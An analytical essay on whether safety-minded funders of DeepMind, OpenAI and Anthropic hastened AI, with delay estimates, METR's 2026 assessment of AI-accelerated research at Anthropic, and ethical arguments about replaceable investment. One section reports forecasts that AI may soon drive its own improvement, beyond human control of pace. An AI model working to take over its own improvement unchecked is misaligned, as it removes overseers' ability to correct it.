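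Disagreement about whether extra safety staff are worth the lost time often comes down to how useful a researcher inside a leading lab is. A researcher who can study the newest models may be worth several outside the lab. But some alignment research also makes AI more useful and easier to sell, and extra time would help governments and courts prepare, as well as researchers. Anyone who thinks, as the LessWrong critic does, that current safety research is unlikely to succeed will value time far more than extra staff.

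### What the labs' defenders can claim

Karnofsky's main defence of OpenAI was that another company in its place would probably have cared less about risk. This was reasonable in 2017 but is less convincing after ChatGPT, because that company would most likely have been Google. Google had been slower to release chatbots, and it already owned DeepMind, whose founders also worried about AGI. The defence is stronger if Facebook, or a start-up with no interest in safety, would have taken the lead instead.

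Anthropic's defenders point to the delay in releasing Claude. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made such chatbots familiar. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the boom might have begun several months earlier.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence that the company was more careful than it had to be. It does not refute the charge that Anthropic's funders made AI arrive sooner, because if nobody had funded the company, there would have been no Claude to delay. The delay slowed AI only compared with Anthropic releasing Claude earlier.

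Safety research is a better defence, because these labs did produce some that might not have existed otherwise. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed how to train a program by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. The program learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what it did. This reduced human supervision enough to make the method practical, and labs later used it to make language models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests.

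The LessWrong critic counts the same method as acceleration, since it helped turn GPT into a product people would pay for. It was probably both safety work and acceleration, because a model that does what its users want is safer in some ways and also sells better. Other work at Anthropic, such as studying what happens inside neural networks, has fewer commercial uses, but the critic thought it had made limited progress. Tallinn agreed that it was an open question whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, and said that doubts about whether a grant does good or harm come up repeatedly in his fund's discussions.

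### Estimates for each funder

The formula for expected delay, (1 − r)·A + r·s·d, can at least show which disagreements matter most. In the table, r is the chance of replacement, d is the wait for late money, and s is the share of that wait the field loses. A is the time the field loses if nobody replaces the money, and here it also covers cases where a lab closed, started much later or stayed much smaller. Each cell gives a best guess, then the values that produce the smallest and largest delay. All the values are guesses, though those for r are based on what is known about other possible funders.

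| Funding | r | A (months) | s | d (months) | Expected delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, DeepMind, 2010 | 0.25 (0.4 to 0.15) | 9 (2 to 24) | 0.25 (0.1 to 0.5) | 9 (6 to 12) | 7.3 (1.4 to 21.3) |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, 2017 | 0.9 (0.98 to 0.85) | 12 (6 to 36) | 0.5 (0.25 to 0.75) | 1 (0.5 to 3) | 1.7 (0.2 to 7.3) |
| Safety-motivated investors, Anthropic, 2021 | 0.67 (0.85 to 0.5) | 2 (0.5 to 6) | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.25) | 3 (1 to 6) | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.8) |
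| FTX, Anthropic, 2022 | 0.1 (0.3 to 0.05) | 2 (0.5 to 6) | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.25) | 6 (3 to 12) | 1.9 (0.4 to 5.9) |

Thiel's result depends almost entirely on A. Changing only A from 2 months to 24 increases the delay from about 2 months to almost 19, while changing only r keeps it between 6 and 8 months. A is so uncertain because DeepMind's largest effect on the field may have been indirect. Musk and others started OpenAI partly to stop Google and DeepMind from getting to AGI first, so OpenAI might not have existed in 2015 without DeepMind. On the other hand, DeepMind was slow to see how much scaling up language models would achieve.

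The estimate for Open Philanthropy depends mostly on r. Nearly three-quarters of the 1.7 months comes from the one in ten chance that OpenAI would have closed. If the LessWrong critic is right that the grant kept the lab alive, r is zero and the delay is a full year. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would easily have found the money, r is close to one and the delay is about two weeks. Neither figure includes the effect of people who joined because of the endorsement, or of anything Karnofsky did on the board to slow the lab down.

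FTX's money was much harder to replace than the 2021 investors' money, but its expected effect is only about a month larger. This is because Anthropic was one of several labs doing similar work, so the field would not have lost much if Anthropic had been smaller for a year. The effect could be much larger if competition from Anthropic later pushed OpenAI and Google to spend more, which is the main reason for allowing A to be as high as six months.

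Adding up the rows would count some months twice, because part of Thiel's effect is that DeepMind provoked the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The largest estimate is for Thiel, who seems to have feared AGI least, so the argument that safety-motivated funders made AI arrive sooner depends on the other three rows, where the best guesses are all under two months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

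Anthropic is improving its models much faster than it used to, which might seem to make its early funders more responsible for speeding up AI. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR took no payment.

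They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits when it reports that the company is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago.

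The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic makes almost 11 months of extra progress in a year at 1.9 times the old pace, and about five months at 1.4 times.

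METR guessed that AI's help with research explained about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against the hardware overhang argument, which held that scaling up early would make later progress more gradual. If AI's help alone can speed up research, progress can jump even without a stock of unused chips.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private version of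 that report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The pace matters under Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the review. She notes that Anthropic had written in its securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

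None of this measures the effect of the early funders. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and both periods came long after FTX invested, when the company was funded by revenue and by investments from much larger firms. To estimate what Tallinn or Bankman-Fried changed, we would have to compare today's AI with AI in a world where Anthropic was smaller or didn't exist. In that world, OpenAI and Google would still be using AI to speed up their research, and might have hired many of the same people.

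METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have shown how much of an investor's money goes to the safety research that is supposed to justify the risk.

The doubling also doesn't multiply the early funders' effect on timing. Suppose they made the whole field reach every stage one month sooner. If progress then doubles in speed, each later milestone still arrives one month sooner, not two. Losing that month probably matters more than losing an earlier one, though, because it comes at the end, when safety researchers would have had the most capable models to study and the most colleagues to help.

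There may be few such months left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully take over its own improvement less than a year away. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If less than a year remains, an extra month would have lengthened the remaining time by at least a twelfth.

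## Whether it is right to fund what others would fund anyway

When accused of helping to speed up AI, Tallinn replies in part that Anthropic would have found the money without him. He is probably right, since the company had perhaps a two in three chance of raising about as much in 2021 without any of its safety-motivated investors. Whether this excuses the people who did invest is a separate question.

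The excuse assumes that funding a lab is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been, and that somebody else would have supplied the same money. If both assumptions are true, the funder did nothing wrong, however dangerous the lab turns out to be.

The first premise is false for some acts. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his employer had a second killer waiting. But murder wrongs the victim whatever happens afterwards, whereas buying shares is wrong, if at all, because of what the company does with the money. Replaceability is therefore a better excuse for an investor than for a killer. It is seldom a complete excuse, because the second premise, that someone else would have provided the money, is seldom certain. A funder with a two in three chance of being replaced is still responsible for a third of the expected harm.

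### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and supporting the family is a strain on his wife. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without scruples who would probably work harder.

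Anyone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams thought they would be overlooking the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. He thought nobody could expect George to treat his deepest convictions as just another consideration to weigh against his rival's enthusiasm.

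George's reason for taking the job would be very similar to Tallinn's hope of displacing investors who care less. But the laboratory has only one vacancy, so George would certainly keep his rival out, whereas a company can sell more shares and accept money from everyone. George also needs the salary, while Tallinn was already rich. On the other hand, George would have to spend his working life on weapons, and Tallinn could invest in Anthropic while campaigning for limits on AI.

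Williams didn't think a person's convictions should always win. In another of his cases, a traveller named Jim can save 19 prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. Tallinn believes AI could kill everyone, so he could say that his own case is more like Jim's. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu in an April 2026 podcast interview that people in AI safety can be much surer of having an effect than of whether it will be good or bad.

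Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover wrote a paper about the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In one of his examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one person's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel uneasy about this, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody could notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers end up just as hungry as they did the first week. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count.

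His example refutes the claim that an investor's own cheque was too small to matter, since an investor who supplies 1% of a round contributes 1% of whatever the round leads to. It doesn't refute the claim that someone else would have supplied the money. If another robber stood behind each bandit, ready to take any bean he left, a bandit who went home would leave the villagers with no more to eat. The villagers could still complain about the bandits and robbers as a group.

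### When every worried investor expects the others to pay

Anthropic's first investors were in roughly this position, since each could say that the others would have bought his shares if he hadn't. If every worried investor reasons like this, together they fund a lab they all think is dangerous, and none of them feels responsible.

AI companies reason the same way. Tallinn told Hsu that a company that slows down alone just drops out of the race. An engineer can make the same argument about a job, and a government can make it about its country's labs. They may all be right, and the race continues partly because they all act on this argument.

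In 2025 Tallinn granted that this was "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective". FDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed. On the more usual view, people should choose the act that causes the best results. Under FDT, they should choose the way of deciding that would have the best results, given that others may decide in the same way. The standard example is a game against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you can cooperate or cheat, and cheating gets you a better result whatever the other player does. But your copy thinks as you do, so if you cheat, it will too, and you would both have done better by cooperating.

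Tallinn uses the term loosely. He said he tries to think about policies instead of single acts, and about how a policy would work for everyone in his "reference class", meaning people who are like him in relevant ways. If that class is rich people who fear AI and can buy shares in a lab, he is in effect deciding for several investors at once. He can't then excuse himself by saying the others would have paid, because their decisions match his. He counted Wei Dai in the same class, and Dai had turned Anthropic down.

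Dai did not accept this account of his refusal, although he had proposed a forerunner of FDT himself. He wrote that he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guessed that human decisions hardly ever match in the way FDT requires, because people differ in their appetite for risk, their moral beliefs and their views of other people's intentions. The only people whose decisions match yours in this way may therefore be copies of you in other universes. Another participant argued that anyone who cooperates because of FDT can influence only other believers in FDT, since everyone else will behave as before.

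Dai is probably right about the theory, but the criticism doesn't depend on it. People were asking "What if everyone did that?" long before decision theory existed. The investors in Anthropic's first round could also have talked to one another and agreed to stay out, or to invest only on certain conditions. If Tallinn had refused to invest and published his reasons, he might have persuaded others.

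The criticism is weaker because venture capitalists didn't share the group's fears and would probably have invested anyway. If the group had jointly refused to invest in 2021, there is about a one in three chance that Anthropic would have had noticeably less money, and its members share responsibility for that chance that their money made a difference. Bankman-Fried could hardly use this excuse, because his money was much harder to replace.

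### Why Wei Dai refused

Dai mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or taking part in work he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias his views and statements in the company's favour.

These reasons would hold even if someone else would have bought every share he turned down. A venture capitalist could have replaced his money, but not his approval as a respected thinker on AI risk. His wish to stay out of dangerous work is much like George's. People who care only about results will find it self-indulgent, because staying out of the work himself doesn't make anyone safer.

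Dai's worry about bias is the most practical of these reasons. Other people rely on his opinions about AI, so if owning shares distorted those opinions, he could mislead many readers without noticing. Tallinn thinks money has this effect on others. He told Hsu that the most obvious reason for well-informed people to dismiss the risks is a financial interest, and cited Upton Sinclair's remark about people whose jobs depend on not understanding something. Tallinn also said that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have created a conflict of interest and got in the way of his work with the Future of Life Institute. Declining was sensible, but the shares are probably a bigger temptation than a board seat.

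### Investing in AI and giving away the gains

Tallinn invests in AI and donates the gains. He defends this policy by saying that well-known founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his gifts are needed most if AI advances quickly.

He gives more when he is richer, but that is a reason to make any good investment, so it doesn't favour AI shares over an index fund. A better reason to hold AI shares is that more money will be needed if AI advances quickly, which is when they should be worth most. Effective altruists call investing for this reason mission hedging.

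Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three units of good if AI advances quickly but only one if it advances slowly. A donor with one dollar can buy ordinary shares, which double in either case, or AI shares, which quadruple if AI advances quickly and become worthless if it advances slowly.

| | Ordinary shares | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly | $2, which does 6 units of good | $4, which does 12 units |
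| AI advances slowly | $2, which does 2 units | Nothing |
| Average | $2 and 4 units | $2 and 6 units |

The AI shares do half as much good again for the same average return. But this assumes that the donor can sell them in time and that buying them does no harm. Let p be the chance that he can't sell before it is too late, r the chance that someone else would have put in the dollar, and h the harm done by a dollar that nobody else would have supplied. Then AI shares are the better choice if

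6(1 − p) − (1 − r)h > 4

If r is two-thirds and he is certain to be able to sell in time, AI shares are better as long as h is below 6. If there is a one in five chance that he can't sell in time, h has to be below 2.4. If the chance is one in three, AI shares can't be better, even if buying them does no harm.

Tallinn's difficulty in selling his Anthropic shares is therefore a serious weakness in the policy, as he has acknowledged. An early investor in a private company needs AI to advance fast enough to make the shares valuable, but slowly enough to leave time to sell them and spend the money.

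Mission hedging makes most sense for someone who buys a few shares on the stock market and has almost no effect on the company. The lead investor in a first round may be increasing the danger he is hedging against. Tallinn's policy therefore depends heavily on his claim that founders can raise money without him. It also depends on how he spends the gains. He told Hsu that much of the safety community's technical research had helped make AI more capable, so some of his donations may also speed up AI.

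### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so they are becoming much easier to sell. But Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

The ethics of owning Anthropic shares has also changed. Tallinn's money went to the company in 2021, but most people who buy its shares today pay another shareholder, so the company's budget hardly depends on them. According to Dina, Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. Many people with savings in funds that track the index will then own a little of Anthropic without having decided to. They have a very good excuse, which is that someone else would own the shares if they didn't. It is also a good excuse for Tallinn to keep his shares,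 but it doesn't settle whether he should have bought them.

Neither Tallinn's stake nor Moskovitz's has an official value, because American companies normally have to list only directors, top executives and owners of more than 5% in their filings. Press reports put Tallinn's at about $18 billion. When Hsu asked him in April about an AI's estimate of $10 billion, he neither confirmed nor corrected it. The New York Times said only that the stake of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was worth billions, in a passage reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The couple moved the stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman wouldn't name the non-profit.

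Anthropic's founders and staff have far more to give. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest private share price because Anthropic (2026) had not yet set an offering price when it announced its filing on 26 October. Pollard's figure was $112 billion, based on the price of the public offering less than a month later.

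The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. These would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reports. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values the company at $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, which would make the 5% worth about $64 billion. The share price had risen by then, so he must have counted fewer shares. He also reports that employees' options and other shares were worth nearly $250 billion at the offering price.

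| Holder | Money for charity | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Gains from his shares, by his own policy | Stake reportedly about $18 billion | Up to him |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Their whole stake | Billions | Already in a non-profit |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $64 billion to $75 billion | Planned |
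| Employees | Whatever they choose to give | They hold nearly $250 billion | Up to each of them |

The founders' promise is the largest in the table, but Sataua notes that, according to the filing, it is voluntary and revocable. OpenAI's donors paid only a small part of what they had pledged, which is a reason for caution about the founders' promise.

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for some of it too. But Tallinn told Hsu that the world almost certainly spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on building AI. One per cent of the founders' pledge would exceed a year's spending on safety.

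### Safety organisations and Anthropic's share price

If even a small part of this money reaches AI safety, much of the field could depend on the price of one company's shares. A 10% fall in that price would cut the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, which by Tallinn's estimate is more than ten years of safety spending.

The price also depends on AI improving AI, which some safety organisations want to stop. Mowshowitz writes that this is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Tallinn told the BBC, as Dina reported, that "that process needs to stop". If a safety group persuaded governments to agree with him, it would probably make its own donors much poorer.

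Even if donors threaten no one, this may lead the head of a small safety group to study how criminals could misuse AI instead of campaigning for a halt, or to criticise OpenAI more readily than Anthropic. Personal ties add to the problem. According to the LessWrong critic who debated Tallinn, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic, and Karnofsky's wife is one of its founders.

So far the two best-known investors have shown little sign of keeping quiet because of their shares. Moskovitz said in November that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn has gone further and called for a halt to training. Their past giving didn't depend much on Anthropic either, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn has said cryptocurrency prices affected how much he could give. The problem will probably be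 worse for groups that rely on donations from Anthropic's employees, who have both shares and jobs to protect.

Owning shares can also make an honest warning less convincing. Dina notes that some critics dismiss stark predictions about AI as advertising for the product. That explanation fits Tallinn's call for a halt poorly, but people who hear that he owns part of Anthropic may still believe it.

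Moving shares into a non-profit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, stops the donors from profiting but leaves the groups they fund dependent on the share price. Selling the shares and investing in something else would fix this, and donors could also pay for several years of work in advance. But a donor who sells gives up the hedge and would have less to spend if AI advanced quickly. For technical research, independence may not be worth that loss, since others can check a study of neural networks fairly easily. It probably is worth it for groups that judge the labs or lobby governments, because their work is useful only if people trust them to criticise Anthropic.
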